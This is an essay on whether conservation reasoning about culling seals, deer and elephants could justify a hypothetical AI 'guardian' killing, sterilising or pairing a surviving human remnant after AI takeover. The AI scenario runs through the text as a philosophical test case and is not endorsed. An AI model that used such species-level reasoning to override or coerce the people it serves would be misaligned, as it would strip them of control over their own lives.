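# Species Protection, Individual Welfare and a Human Remnant Guarded by AI

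## Protecting a species and protecting its members

Conservation usually protects a species by protecting its members, but sometimes the two aims conflict. In August 2011 NOAA Fisheries, the United States agency responsible for marine mammals, decided to kill a nine-year-old male Hawaiian monk seal known as KE18. Fewer than 1,200 of these seals then remained, all in or near the Hawaiian archipelago. At Kure Atoll, a remote breeding site with about 100 seals, KE18 had been biting newly weaned pups and holding them under water. Aggressive males had injured ten of the 13 pups weaned there that year, and two of the ten had disappeared and probably died. No licensed facility had room to keep KE18, and in *Lethal Removal Of Aggressive Hawaiian Monk Seals On Kure Atoll* (2011) the agency called killing him necessary for the long-term survival of the species.

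KE18 survived largely by luck. The team that went to kill him never found him where they could do it safely, and then a place in captivity became available. According to NOAA Fisheries' *KE18* (2017), a field crew caught him at another atoll in January 2012 and sent him to a research laboratory in California.

The same conflict could arise for people. Suppose AI systems had taken control of the world and a small human population, a human remnant, survived. Suppose also that an AI held effective power over the remnant and claimed to use that power for the remnant's survival. Anyone in that position, human or machine, is a guardian. Could a guardian justify killing, sterilising, moving or pairing people for the sake of humanity, with the kind of reasoning used to condemn KE18?

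The situation is hypothetical, but the comparison with conservation already appears in debates about AI. Some people hope that advanced AI would keep humans much as conservationists keep rare animals. *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls this wishful thinking. Its main objection is that an AI would probably end up with strange desires of its own and no wish to preserve anything. It adds that human conservation is selective, since people rally to protect pandas but neglect the giant earwig. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, from the same site, observes that some horses survived the arrival of the car because they stayed useful and others because people liked them. A guardian might therefore speak of saving the species while acting only on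 its own preference, which is why the definition says only that it claims to act for the population's survival.

### Two reasons for removing one seal

NOAA had two reasons for acting against KE18. The first was that he was likely to keep attacking individual pups, which is a reason to stop him that doesn't depend on any theory about species. The second was a species-level ground, meaning a reason for acting on individuals that appeals to the survival or character of their species. Charles Littnan, who led NOAA's monk seal research, used this kind of reason when he asked how many future offspring the species had lost with the young females KE18 attacked, as The Garden Island reported in *Monk seal escapes sealed fate*. He told the Associated Press that a female KE18 killed would probably have had four or five pups (McAvoy 2012, *Hawaiian monk seal sent to Waikiki to save species*).

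The agency's aim of protecting the species affected what it was willing to do. Young males of many seal species attack smaller animals and sometimes kill them. According to NOAA, these deaths become alarming when a species has few members, because one male can then noticeably reduce the whole population. A drowning pup presumably suffers no less when its species has a million members.

An earlier programme relied more on the species-level justification. At Laysan Island in the early 1980s, adult males outnumbered females by about two to one, and mating males were injuring and killing females. Johanos, Becker and colleagues (2010), in *Impacts of Sex Ratio Reduction on Male Aggression*, report that managers removed 37 males between 1984 and 1994 to even the ratio. Aggression killed an average of 4.1 per cent of adult females a year before the removals and 0.3 per cent afterwards. There was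 no comparison island without removals, and natural processes also helped to shift the ratio. Even so, the drop is large, and it came from managing the population's sex ratio, whereas the plan for KE18 dealt with one dangerous animal.

### Holism and individualism

Holism is the view that a whole, such as a species or an ecosystem, has moral value beyond that of its members. Individualism is the view that only individual beings matter morally in themselves, so a species matters through its members. Holists can value individuals too, since holism requires only that some groups also have value, as Stepanenko (2022) points out in *Prolegomena to Christian Environmental Ethics*. Individualists disagree about which individuals count. Some include only beings with minds, while others include every living thing.

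Stepanenko distinguishes the two views with a hypothetical case in which people sterilise the last animals of a species without harming any of them, and the species dies out. A species holist would see something wrong in the extinction itself, but an animal-rights individualist would not.

Holists hold that extinction is a real loss beyond the deaths of individual animals. Holmes Rolston III, an American environmental philosopher, argued in *Duties to endangered species* (1985) that a species is a living form which each individual inherits, embodies and passes on, and that extinction stops this historical flow. Individualists answer that a species feels nothing. Animal Ethics' *Why we should give moral consideration to sentient beings rather than ecosystems* treats sentience, the capacity for experience, as the decisive difference between individuals and groups. Individualists can still regret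 an extinction for the sake of the animals who died in it or the people and animals who depended on the species, but they deny that there is a further loss to the species itself.

Holists can oppose killing animals, and individualists can accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* (2002) describes two individualist theories that disagree about this. Utilitarians add up everyone's pleasures and pains, or satisfied and frustrated interests, and so may accept harm to some when others gain more. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan held that any animal with beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of its future has a right not to be treated merely as a means. A utilitarian could support the removals at Laysan because of the females saved, without appealing to the value of the species. A holist could value the monk seal as a species and still think some ways of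 saving it are forbidden.

Matzke (2003), in *A Pluralistic Humean Environmental Ethic*, notes that holism can also be human-centred, if human groups such as cultures are what matters most. Someone who cares nothing for ecosystems could therefore still believe that humanity has a value beyond the lives of its members. A guardian would need this belief for its appeal to the species to add anything to an appeal to people.

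### Population, species and ecosystem

Anyone who values wholes has to say which ones. Lancaster University's *What is "holistic environmental ethics"?* treats this as the first question for a holist and gives examples ranging from the family to the biosphere. It also distinguishes the factual claim that a whole is cohesive from the claim that it matters morally. A herd, for example, may be closely knit and still have no moral weight of its own.

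Conservation arguments often shift between protecting populations, species and ecosystems. A population is a group of one species that lives in one area and breeds mostly within the group, like the seals of Kure. A species is the larger lineage to which such populations belong. Biologists define species in several ways, most familiarly by which organisms can breed together. An ecosystem is all the living things in a place, together with the soil, water and other non-living things they interact with.

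Protecting one population can conflict with protecting the species. Releasing KE18 on a different Hawaiian island would have protected the seals at Kure, but NOAA rejected the idea because he might attack pups wherever he landed, which would have left the species no better off. The conflict can also run the other way. *Range-wide genetic connectivity of the Hawaiian monk seal and implications for translocation* (2010) explains that moving seals between islands may help more of them survive, but may also disrupt their adaptations to local conditions if the island groups are truly separate.

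A cull is the planned killing of some animals to reduce or reshape a population. Deer are usually culled for the sake of the ecosystem, so that the forest they are stripping can recover. J. Baird Callicott, building on the "land ethic" of the forester Aldo Leopold, defended deer hunting on this ground. The deer species is typically not in danger, and the benefit that justifies the killing goes mostly to other living things.

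The argument for the deer cull does not directly apply to a guardian of humanity, which would be acting on a species for that species' own sake. Someone could accept that a forest outweighs some deer without thinking that humanity outweighs some humans. An ecosystem holist might even welcome a smaller human population, or none. The monk seal case is a closer parallel because the animals that would lose and those that would gain belong to the same species. They are still different individuals, though, and many of those that would gain do not yet exist.

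If everyone alive belonged to a single remnant, losing that population would mean losing the species. If several remnants survived apart, the guardian would face the same questions as the seal managers, including whether to move people between groups for the benefit of the species.

### Why small populations die out

Most small populations were once large and shrank for reasons other than their size. The monk seal, for example, was declining by about 4 per cent a year around 2010 because young seals were starving, falling prey to sharks and getting entangled in fishing debris. Once a population is small, however, its size becomes a danger in itself, and that danger would give a guardian its strongest species-level reason to interfere.

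The simplest risk to a small population is chance variation in births and deaths. Good and bad luck average out in a large population but may not in a tiny one. If only four babies are born in a year, there is about one chance in eight that all four are the same sex. A single epidemic, storm or failed harvest can also wipe out a small group whose births would otherwise have kept pace with its deaths.

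Inbreeding works more slowly. Most individuals carry a few harmful gene variants that do little damage as long as the other copy of the gene works. Relatives tend to carry the same variants, so their offspring are more likely to inherit two harmful copies and to die young or have trouble breeding. After enough generations in a small group, all potential mates are related, so inbreeding happens even if no one prefers relatives.

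Loss of genetic variety is a separate process, although the two usually go together. A parent passes on only half of its genes to each offspring, so a rare variant can disappear if, by chance, no carrier passes it on. New mutations replace lost variants far too slowly to help a small group. The population may look healthy for a long time and then encounter a disease that no remaining member can resist. Each of these problems shrinks the population further, which makes all of them worse, a spiral that conservation biologists call an extinction vortex.

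Biologists use effective population size to judge how vulnerable a population is, because a headcount does not show this. Effective size is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic variety as fast as the real one does. In the idealised population, the sexes are equal in number, mating is random and every adult has the same chance of becoming a parent. A real population's effective size is generally smaller than its headcount. If five males father all the young of fifty females, the population has 55 breeding animals but loses variety about as fast as an idealised population of 18. Male monk seals do not usually become dominant until they are 14 or 15, as McAvoy reports, so a count of adult males probably overstates how many father pups.

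A population is viable if it is large and varied enough to have a chosen chance of lasting a chosen time. A planner who accepts a 95 per cent chance of lasting a century will accept a smaller population than one who wants a 99 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. Planners can use genetics to estimate what each standard requires, but not to decide which standard is right. A guardian that picked the stricter standard would also give itself more reason to intervene.

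Even when a danger of this kind is real, controlling individuals may not be the right remedy. Miyoko Sakashita, a lawyer at the Center for Biological Diversity, told the Associated Press that removing a seal may be necessary when the population is too small to bear any losses, but she called the episode a symptom of the species' wider decline towards extinction. The species has since recovered somewhat. NOAA Fisheries' *Hawaiian Monk Seal* puts the population at about 1,600 and rising, and cites the agency's recovery work as a key reason. That work included much besides removing males. A guardian that ran the world could often address the cause directly by giving the remnant more land or better medicine.

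### What a guardian might control

A guardian's interventions fall under three headings: numbers, reproduction and membership.

Controlling numbers means deciding how many individuals live, in total or in one place. Culling is the bluntest method. Relocation changes local numbers without killing, and it can work well. *Translocation as a Tool for Conservation of the Hawaiian Monk Seal* (Baker, Becker and colleagues, 2011) describes how managers moved 21 adult males more than 1,000 kilometres from Laysan to the main Hawaiian Islands. Only one was seen to return, and the moved seals appeared to survive about as well as local ones. But relocation requires somewhere to send the animals. Seals released earlier at Johnston Atoll had vanished, and NOAA judged that sending the seal KE18 there would amount to killing him, perhaps less humanely than doing so directly.

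Control of reproduction means deciding who has offspring, how many and with whom. It includes fertility control, the use of contraception or sterilisation to limit births, although managers often use this to control numbers. It also includes chosen pairings, in which a manager selects mates to limit inbreeding and keep genetic variety. The two can have opposite aims, since a guardian has reason to prevent births in a crowded population and to demand them in a tiny remnant.

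Control of membership means deciding who counts as belonging to a species or population. Some managers, for example, kill or sterilise hybrids, the offspring of two species, to keep a species distinct. They are enforcing a standard of what the species should be, and the number of animals may hardly matter. With a human remnant, the same power could extend to altering people. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, imagines an AI that preserves a version of humanity edited to suit its own taste, much as people might edit painful parasites out of nature. Such a guardian could report that the species was thriving after changing what counted as a member of it.

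### Four possible verdicts

There are four possible answers to whether a guardian may control individuals for the good of the group: yes for both animals and people, yes for animals only, yes for people only, or no for both. The answer may differ by the kind of control. For example, a person can consistently reject all killing but accept some limits on births.

The ordinary view, also built into law, is that killing some members of a species to protect the species is permissible only for nonhuman animals. NOAA's permit allowed it to kill up to ten aggressive adult male seals over five years as a last resort, and no conservation agency holds such a permit for people. Defenders of this view have to name a difference between humans and other animals that justifies the difference in treatment. Common candidates are reason, moral agency and the ability to refuse consent. Any answer based on superior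 intelligence is harder to defend if an AI guards humans, because the AI might be more intelligent than they are.

Regan and others who hold that many animals have rights of the same basic kind as ours forbid control in both cases. They can allow someone to stop an attacking seal but reject removing harmless ones to improve a ratio. Their difficulty is that if a species could survive only by such means, they must accept its extinction.

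Few people openly defend permitting sacrifice in both cases. Callicott's 1980 version of the land ethic implied it, because it gave value only to the biotic community, which includes humans. Critics took this as proof that the theory was wrong, and Regan called it "environmental fascism". Callicott later revised his position to rank duties to human communities first. Some utilitarians reach a similar position because they would weigh like interests equally in any species, and so have no absolute rule against sacrificing people when the results are good enough.

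The parity argument is that if animals may be killed or controlled for the good of a whole, people may be too. Someone who is sure that the seal removals were right may conclude that a guardian would be right to do the same to people, while someone who is sure that this would be wrong may conclude that the removals were wrong as well. Anyone who would permit control of animals but not of people has to reject the inference from one case to the other.

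Permission for people only would also break the link, but no established school appears to defend it. The best argument for it would be that people, unlike animals, can consent to limits on their own numbers and births. A rule that a human community adopts for itself might therefore be legitimate even though the same rule would be an imposition on seals. That argument supports self-government, but it does little to justify a guardian that sets such limits without asking the people it guards.

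Matzke doubts that every conflict between individuals and wholes has a single correct answer. On his pluralist view, both have moral standing, neither always takes priority, and a reasonable decision can still involve a wrong. Callicott worries that this sort of pluralism fails to guide action, a concern that is more serious when the decision-maker is a guardian nobody can overrule.

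## Shooting deer for the good of the land, and whether the same reasoning covers people

The best-known version of the parity argument starts with Callicott's defense of deer culls, which relied on a rule of right action that Leopold published in 1949. In 1980, Callicott added that environmentalists apply the same logic to people.

In *A Sand County Almanac*, Leopold (1949) proposed that an action is right when it helps to "preserve the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community" and wrong when it does the opposite. The biotic community is an ecosystem regarded as a society, in which soils, waters, plants and animals depend on one another somewhat as the people of a town do. Leopold wanted the land ethic to make people see themselves as members of the community and stop acting as its conquerors.

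Leopold had seen one American state after another kill off its wolves. The deer then multiplied, ate every bush and seedling, stripped the trees as high as a saddle horn, and starved. He went on hunting and saw no conflict with his ethic. His account contains two reasons for a cull, since without one the mountain loses its plants and the deer die slowly of hunger. An individualist can accept a cull that spares deer from starvation, so the later dispute was about the loss of plants.

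### Callicott's case against animal liberation

In *Animal Liberation* (1980), Callicott used Leopold's rule to criticize the movement to free animals from human use. He argued that the good of the biotic community is the ultimate measure of right and wrong. Shooting a white-tailed deer may therefore be a duty where the species has become too numerous, while a rare animal such as the lynx deserves special care. On this view, a honeybee has a stronger claim on us than a rabbit, though the rabbit is more sensitive, because the natural economy depends on bees and has plenty of rabbits.

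Many animal liberationists, by contrast, follow Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, in holding that pain is bad whoever feels it. Callicott thought this led to absurd results. Consistent followers of Bentham would have to regard wolves and cougars as cruel murderers. They would also have to count it a kindness when a farmer let his cows into a shady wood above a trout stream, even though the cows would ruin both the wood and the stream. Farm animals, he wrote, are living artefacts that centuries of breeding have made dependent on people, and most would starve or freeze in their first winter if set free. He also wrote that he saw nothing wrong with pain, since it tells an animal that something is damaging its body.

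His most general argument was a reply to Bentham, who had called a community a fictitious body whose interest is simply the sum of its members' interests. Callicott replied that even a real person's interests are not the sum of her cells' interests, because hard exercise strains and destroys cells but still does her good. A society or a forest might likewise have a good that differs from the total of its members' goods. The comparison shows how a whole can gain while some of its parts lose, but it is much weaker as a defence of killing, because a deer, unlike a cell, experiences its own life.

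### From deer to people

Callicott argued that an individual deer's value falls as the number of deer rises, and that environmentalists apply the same logic to human beings, "however reluctantly and painfully". He suggested that because people are omnivores, there should perhaps be about twice as many of them as there are bears, allowing for the difference in size. He called the four billion people then alive a disaster for the biotic community. He also quoted the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wanted no rescue vehicles in wilderness areas and held that spectacular efforts to save one life make sense only when people are scarce. By that reasoning, the members of a small human remnant would be precious only while there were few of them.

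Callicott insisted that the moral worth of individuals, including humans, depends on their relation to the whole. He did not propose killing people to reduce their numbers, but he praised the outlook of past tribal peoples, who, he wrote, had controlled their populations by abstinence, abortion, infanticide and stylised warfare.

Callicott compared this view with Plato's *Republic* to show that it could count as ethics. Plato's rulers breed citizens like dogs, pairing the best with the best, and run a rigged lottery so that anyone denied a partner will blame chance. Callicott found the proposals "apparently inhuman" but took Plato's standing as evidence that holism has a respectable history. Plato's example is closer than a deer cull to what an AI guardian might do, because his rulers serve a human community and control who has children with whom.

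Written out in steps, the parity argument that critics found in the land ethic is this:

1. An action is right when it serves the good of the biotic community.
2. Killing some deer can serve that good, and when it does, people may kill them.
3. People are members of the biotic community too.
4. So when killing some people would serve that good, others may kill them.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 gives the sole test of right action. If there are other tests, killing a person could pass this one and fail another, and people could have protections that deer lack. Callicott ruled out that possibility in 1980 when he wrote that the effect on ecological systems is the decisive factor "in every case".

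Regan's phrase "environmental fascism" comes from *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), where he treated the conclusion as a refutation of the land ethic. Callicott's *The land ethic* and Hassan's *Inherit the Wasteland* (2021) cite page 262 for the phrase, but Peped's *Ethical Theories and the Environment* cites page 362, presumably because someone miscopied a digit.

Other philosophers raised objections similar to Regan's. William Aiken wrote in 1984 that the land ethic would make it our duty to eliminate 90 per cent of humanity, and Frederick Ferré argued in 1996 that it would make exterminating "excess people" right. In *Reply* (1990), Callicott called Regan's charge "importunate" and thanked the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette for defending him against it. In 1996 Shrader-Frechette made much the same complaint herself, objecting that the land ethic subordinates human welfare to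 the biotic community "in all cases".

### Callicott's reply

In *The land ethic*, Callicott agreed that any theory with this consequence would be "monstrous" but denied that Leopold's had it. Leopold had described the growth of ethics as a series of "accretions", or additions. As families joined into tribes, tribes into nations and nations into a loose world community, each larger group brought new duties without cancelling the old ones. A citizen who pays taxes still has to look after her children. The land ethic adds new duties in the same way, so the duty to respect human rights remains in force. On this reading, step 1 gives one of several tests of right action.

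He also argued that rules which suit one kind of community need not suit another. Murder and robbery break up human groups, and every human group condemns them, but an ecosystem depends on its members eating one another. Killing a deer, unlike killing a person, is therefore not wrong in itself, although it may be wrong because of who does it, how or why. People can belong to the biotic community, as step 3 requires, and still be protected by the rules of their human communities.

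Both points rest on a theory of where ethics comes from that Callicott took from David Hume and Charles Darwin. They traced morality to feelings that hold groups together, some of which, such as patriotism, attach to the group itself. In *Solidarity with Animals*, Callicott (2023) still objected that the leading theories of animal ethics give no role to sympathy, compassion or affection.

Layers of duty can conflict, however, and Shrader-Frechette had asked how the land ethic would rank them. Leopold left no ranking, so Callicott supplied two rules. The first puts duties arising from older and closer communities before those arising from newer and more impersonal ones. The second puts duties that protect stronger interests before those that protect weaker ones. In *My Reply*, an answer to a volume by his critics, Callicott explained that people should apply the rules in that order, and that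 the second either confirms or reverses the result of the first.

Callicott worked through a case posed by another philosopher, Gary Varner. In it, a national referendum would restrict logging in the old forests of the Pacific Northwest to save the spotted owl, but 10,000 loggers would lose their jobs. Under the first rule, an American voter should side with the loggers, who are fellow human beings and fellow citizens, whereas the owls are only fellow members of the biotic community. Varner applied only this rule and concluded that a follower of Callicott would have to vote against protecting the owl.

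Callicott then applied the second rule. The owl faces extinction and the old forest faces destruction. The loggers would lose their work and way of life, but governments can compensate and retrain them. The owl and the forest have more at stake, so the second rule reverses the first and the voter should support the restriction. Callicott added that the answer would change if the choice were between felling millions of 400-year-old trees and killing thousands of 40-year-old loggers. The first rule would favour the loggers, and the second would not reverse it because their lives would be at stake.

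The two rules seem to permit a deer cull, as he would want. The deer and the forest both belong to the biotic community, so the first rule favours neither, and under the second the survival of the forest outweighs the lives of some deer. If people were doing the damage, the first rule would favour the people, and the second would not reverse that result because of their interest in staying alive. A follower of the revised land ethic could therefore shoot deer to save a forest but refuse to shoot people.

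### Weak points in the two rules

Callicott gives clear cases for the first rule, such as family before city, but no general method for ranking communities. Age and closeness do not always go together, since a church may be older than a nation but less intimate than a workplace. The biotic community is older than any human family, yet Callicott ranks duties to it behind duties to families, presumably because people recognised it so late. It is also unclear what counts as a single community. Shrader-Frechette objected that biotic communities are too vague, overlapping and changeable to create duties, and Callicott replied in 1990 that human ones are no better. His examples included neighbours, religious believers, bankers, and the European Economic Community, which was then growing while its Soviet-led counterpart shrank. The reply defends biotic communities well, but it makes human communities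 harder to rank.

The ranking also depends on who is applying it. Callicott says, and few people would dispute, that he owes more to his own mother than to the mother of Wendy Donner, one of his critics. By the same logic, an American has more reason than a Canadian to side with the loggers. This weakens the rules as an argument against culling people. Human beings come first because the person applying the rules is human, and the rules don't settle whether they would come first for a non-human agent. On Regan's view, by contrast, each individual has rights regardless of who is deciding.

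The second rule needs some way to compare the interests of a forest or a species with those of a person. In 1990 Callicott had written that he did not think biological communities had interests. When he later stated the rule, he used "interests" only for lack of a better word, and he did not explain how to measure their strength. He compares the threat to the owl and the forest with genocide, and if he means this literally, extinction might outweigh the deaths of a few people. His own example avoids this harder comparison by weighing the loggers' lives against trees rather than a whole species. If saving the owl required killing ten loggers, he would presumably want the loggers spared, but the second rule as he states it does not guarantee that.

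The human remnant faces a more serious problem when the whole at stake is itself human. Callicott discusses a young man, described by the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who must choose between staying with his mother in occupied France and leaving to join the Free French. Under the first rule he should stay, because family is the closer community. Callicott says the second rule reverses this, because the existence of France is at stake and his mother would suffer only despair. But if she were Jewish and would die in a camp unless he hid her, Callicott says he should stay.

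A guardian could put humanity in the place of France. The first rule would give people some protection, because their families are closer communities than humanity as a whole, but an endangered human community counts heavily under the second. Judging by what Callicott says of the Jewish mother, this would not justify killing people. It might justify measures that take no lives, such as deciding who has children with whom, since a guardian could class the resulting misery with the mother's despair. The reply that rules out culling people for the sake of a forest is therefore much weaker against controlling people for the sake of humanity.

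The comparison has an important limit, though, because the young man decides for himself. Callicott's rules help a person work out what he owes, but they don't by themselves show that someone else may force him to do it.

### Whether "fascism" is the right charge

Hassan argues that people who accuse the land ethic of ecofascism may mean two different things. One is a political ideology that ties a race or nation to its homeland and usually calls for a strong leader. The Nazis' "blood and soil" doctrine is the historical model, and the 2019 Christchurch shooter called himself an ecofascist. Nothing in holism about ecosystems favours one race over another, so this charge against the land ethic fails.

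Hassan's other sense of ecofascism is the view that states should restrict fundamental rights, including the rights to life and to have children, to the extent that exercising them harms the environment. He thinks this is what Regan and the others were really worried about, and that the worry is fair. Citing the philosopher Y. S. Lo, he also says that holists must either borrow ideas foreign to holism to protect individuals or admit that the good of the whole may override vital human interests.

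The dilemma is less damaging if holism is defined more broadly, so that individuals can matter too. Callicott's revised theory still fits that definition, but it lacks the advantage he claimed for the land ethic in 1980, which was that it settled conflicts between individuals by reference to a single good. The revised theory has several kinds of duty and two contestable rules for ranking them.

Hassan mainly argues that people who value only human beings face the same charge. Environmental damage accumulates, so the longer societies wait, the harsher the remedy must be. He cites United Nations estimates that keeping warming to 1.5°C would have required emission cuts of 3.3 per cent a year from 2010, but 7.6 per cent a year from 2020. He also doubts that people will cut their consumption without compulsion, because each person's share of the damage is tiny and most of the benefit goes to people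 not yet born. Anyone who wants humanity to survive may then have to accept severe coercion, whether or not ecosystems matter in themselves. Hassan notes that even the libertarian Robert Nozick allowed that violating rights might be permissible to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

Hassan's argument is convincing for some kinds of coercion but much less so for killing. Someone who values only people has to count every death as a loss of what she is trying to protect, while under Callicott's 1980 theory the death of a surplus person hardly counted as a loss. Hassan's definition is also loose about mild measures, since he includes tax breaks for people who recycle, which take away nobody's rights. Uncomfortably, though, a guardian of a human remnant could use his argument to defend strict control as the only way to prevent a catastrophe for those people and their descendants, without claiming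 that the species has any value of its own.

### Which step to give up

A holist could consistently keep Callicott's 1980 theory unchanged and accept step 4, but none of the philosophers in this dispute does. Callicott himself later treated step 4 as a reason to reject any theory that implied it.

Regan rejects step 1 because he thinks each deer has rights that the good of a forest cannot override, so the argument cannot be extended to people. A drawback of his view is that plants and soils have no claims of their own. If deer were eating the last plants of some species, he could not justify shooting the deer for the plants' sake, just as he would not give an animal stronger rights because its species was rare.

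Utilitarians also reject step 1, but they can still support the cull that Leopold's story suggests, since shooting some deer may spare many others from starving. This raises the question of whether killing some people could be justified if it spared many others from suffering. Utilitarians can answer that people can usually grow more food, move elsewhere or choose to have fewer children, and that anyone living under the threat of a cull would be terrified. These answers are good in most circumstances, but they depend on facts, and a guardian could claim that the facts had changed.

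Defenders of the ordinary view can accept the first three steps, provided that step 1 is only one test among several. They say that people can reason, use language and plan their lives, and that beings with these abilities have protections that deer lack. Callicott set out the usual objection in 1980, which Regan calls the argument from marginal cases. Infants and some severely disabled people lack the same abilities, and hardly anyone thinks they may be hunted or used in painful experiments. A defender who wants to protect them needs another reason, and the obvious one is that they are fellow human beings.

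In his later work, Callicott also relies on that ground. He keeps step 2 and step 3 but denies that the biotic community is the only one whose claims count. He can then defend shooting deer without defending a cull of people, as most people want a theory to do. But he has to say which communities come first and how much the survival of a whole community is worth, and so far he has answered mainly by example.

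## Controlling elephant numbers in Kruger National Park

From 1967 to 1994, managers of South Africa's Kruger National Park killed about 500 elephants a year. Like the deer culls that Callicott defended, the killing was meant to protect an ecosystem. The managers believed that too many elephants would strip the park of its trees and the species that need them. Kruger is a better test of that reasoning than Leopold's mountain because scientists recorded the effects of decades of control, including on the surviving animals.

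Ivory hunters had emptied the area of elephants by 1900. One reappeared in 1905, according to Africa Geographic's summary of the park's management plan, and by 1958 elephants occupied most of the park. Managers then set a ceiling of about 7,000, with room to vary between 6,000 and 8,500, according to *Ecological basis of the new elephant management policy for Kruger National Park* (Whyte, 2004). National Geographic's *Desperate measure* (2008) puts the number of elephants culled at 14,562, while Daily Maverick, a South African news outlet, puts it at 14,629. Ian Whyte, the park's elephant specialist, saw many of the culls and told National Geographic that "you had to shut your mind to it".

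An animal rights group challenged the policy in late 1994, and after a public debate the national parks agency, SANParks, suspended culling on 4 May 1995. The government lifted the moratorium from 1 May 2008, though the Mail & Guardian reported that the environment minister called culling the "option of last resort". The Department of Environmental Affairs and Tourism's *National Norms and Standards for the Management of Elephants in South Africa* (2008) required managers to have an approved culling plan, written with the help of an elephant specialist. The plan had to give evidence that elephant numbers conflicted with the agreed objectives for the land, and that the specialist had considered and rejected every other method. Revised rules took effect in April 2023, and Daily Maverick's *Culling elephants is a last resort* (2026) lists much the same conditions.

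Kruger has not gone back to culling families. Zungu and Slotow (2022), in *A systematic review of the success and unintended consequences of management interventions*, knew of no such cull in South Africa since 1995. The park now has between 28,000 and 39,000 elephants, at least four times the old ceiling, according to SANParks figures in Briefly News' *951 Elephants Died in Kruger Over 6 Years, SANParks Explains the Causes*. The agency killed 207 between 2020 and 2025, but says it was responding to repeated conflicts with neighbouring communities, not trying to reduce the population. Some smaller reserves may resume culling. Officials in KwaZulu-Natal province told Parliament in June 2026 that they would have to cull 1,220 elephants in reserves they consider above capacity, according to Pinnock (2026), in *Ezemvelo seems set on a massive elephant cull in KZN*. Officials in North West province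 want to remove 1,000 from the Madikwe reserve over five years.

### Killing, vaccinating and moving

Elephant cows and their calves live in family groups led by an older female, the matriarch. The 2008 rules forbade culling only part of a family. Cullers have typically shot the matriarch first and the youngest last. Zungu and Slotow cite a legal review that found this method probably inhumane and illegal in South Africa, though no court has ruled on it.

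Culling is the only available method that cuts numbers substantially at once. It also leaves a younger population with more food per animal, which then breeds faster, so managers have to keep culling to stop numbers rebounding. If a population grows by 7 per cent a year, as Whyte assumes, holding it at 7,000 means removing about 490 elephants every year, which is close to what Kruger did. Setting a higher limit means killing more elephants each year. Ferreira, Greaver and Simms (2017), in *Elephant population growth in Kruger National Park, South Africa*, counted at least 17,086 elephants in 2015, and holding that population steady at the same growth rate would mean killing almost 1,200 a year.

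A contraceptive vaccine can prevent births, and a helicopter crew can dart the cows without capturing them. The dart carries proteins from the coating of pig eggs. The cow's immune system makes antibodies against these proteins, and the antibodies also bind to the coating of her own eggs and keep sperm out. The vaccine does not appear to harm the calf if the cow is already pregnant. Zungu and Slotow report that it has stopped all births in small reserves where staff could treat every cow, and has been more than 95 per cent effective in some larger populations. An 11-year study at the Makalali reserve found no lasting change in social behaviour. Treated cows can breed again, although nobody knows whether this is still true after more than a decade of treatment. Researchers gave up an earlier hormone treatment after it kept ten Kruger cows in heat for a year, which caused trouble in their herds.

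The vaccine needs regular boosters, and managers may have to treat up to three-quarters of the animals each year to shrink a population. South African reserves vaccinated 811 cows in 2017, whereas Kruger must have several thousand cows. Contraception also reduces numbers slowly, as old animals die. In the short run it can only stabilise a population, which is all Whyte wrote that it could do. Meanwhile the herds age, and some may go years without a calf, so Zungu and Slotow recommend allowing some births.

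Contraception works slowly, so delaying it can make a manageable problem look like an emergency. The 2026 article in Daily Maverick accuses the authorities at Madikwe of failing to carry out contraception from 2020 onwards. It argues that the vaccine would have brought breeding under control by 2026, when the authorities were pressing for a cull. The article is an opinion piece by opponents of the cull, but any guardian could neglect a mild remedy and then claim that a harsh one was necessary.

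Moving elephants, which biologists call translocation, avoids both killing and contraception. Managers sedate a family, transport it to another reserve and keep it in a fenced camp before releasing it. Researchers found raised stress hormones in relocated elephants as long as 24 years after release. Some elephants walk back, in one case about 300 kilometres, and relocated elephants have killed far more people than other elephants have. Relocation can also create the same problems elsewhere. The elephants taken to Hluhluwe-Imfolozi Park doubled in number every ten years, and those taken to the Venetia-Limpopo reserve caused more than 63 per cent of the tree loss there. Few places can take more elephants. In 2004, Whyte expected to find homes for only about 60 Kruger elephants a year.

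### The orphans at Pilanesberg

Before culling whole families became the rule, Kruger's cullers sometimes killed the adults and older juveniles and spared the young. In the 1980s and 1990s, managers moved some of these orphans to Pilanesberg National Park to found a new population. The orphans in the early transfers were all under ten years old. Hym Ebedes defended the programme to CBS News, saying he had considered that the calves might not adjust well but that there was no other option.

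From 1992, young male elephants at Pilanesberg began killing white rhinos. Slotow and van Dyk (2001), in *Role of delinquent young "orphan" male elephants in high mortality*, reconstructed the park's records and estimated that the elephants killed up to 49. These males were coming into musth, a period of high testosterone and aggression in which bulls compete for mates, about ten years earlier than normal. Older bulls usually suppress musth in younger ones, but Pilanesberg had none.

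In 1998, managers brought six bulls aged 25 to 35 from Kruger to another park. The young males' musth there became shorter, and according to Science News' *Really big guys restrain youth violence*, Slotow said that the newcomers had settled them down. This compares one park before and after the bulls arrived, so something else might have changed at the same time. Growing up is a weak alternative explanation for the change, because musth normally becomes more regular as bulls mature. The 2008 rules required managers to introduce bulls aged 25 to 35 where the only males are juveniles.

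The damage to females was harder to see. *Effects of social disruption in elephants persist decades after culling* (Shannon, Slotow and colleagues, 2013) compared Pilanesberg's herds, about 200 elephants, with about 1,500 at Amboseli in Kenya, where people had disturbed them relatively little. Between 2007 and 2010, the researchers parked 100 metres from a family, played a recorded call from a female elephant and filmed the response. A family that senses a threat bunches together around its young, so a family that bunches for some calls and not others can probably tell which callers are a threat.

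In one experiment, researchers played elephant calls to 39 families at Amboseli (84 playbacks) and 14 families at Pilanesberg (57 playbacks). The calls came from familiar females, less familiar females from the same park and strangers from the other park. Amboseli families bunched more in response to strangers than to familiar callers, while Pilanesberg families showed no clear difference. The Pilanesberg estimate is imprecise, so the experiment could have missed a weaker version of the Amboseli response there.

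A further experiment is more convincing. Older females usually dominate younger ones, so the researchers altered calls to make the same unfamiliar caller sound 15, 25, 35, 45 or 55 years old. They made 81 playbacks to 32 families at Amboseli and 52 to 13 families at Pilanesberg. Amboseli families bunched more when the caller sounded older. At Pilanesberg the estimated effect of age was almost exactly zero, and the difference between the two parks was statistically significant. Pilanesberg families bunched about as often overall, so they were still wary of strangers, but they failed to direct that caution at the most dominant callers.

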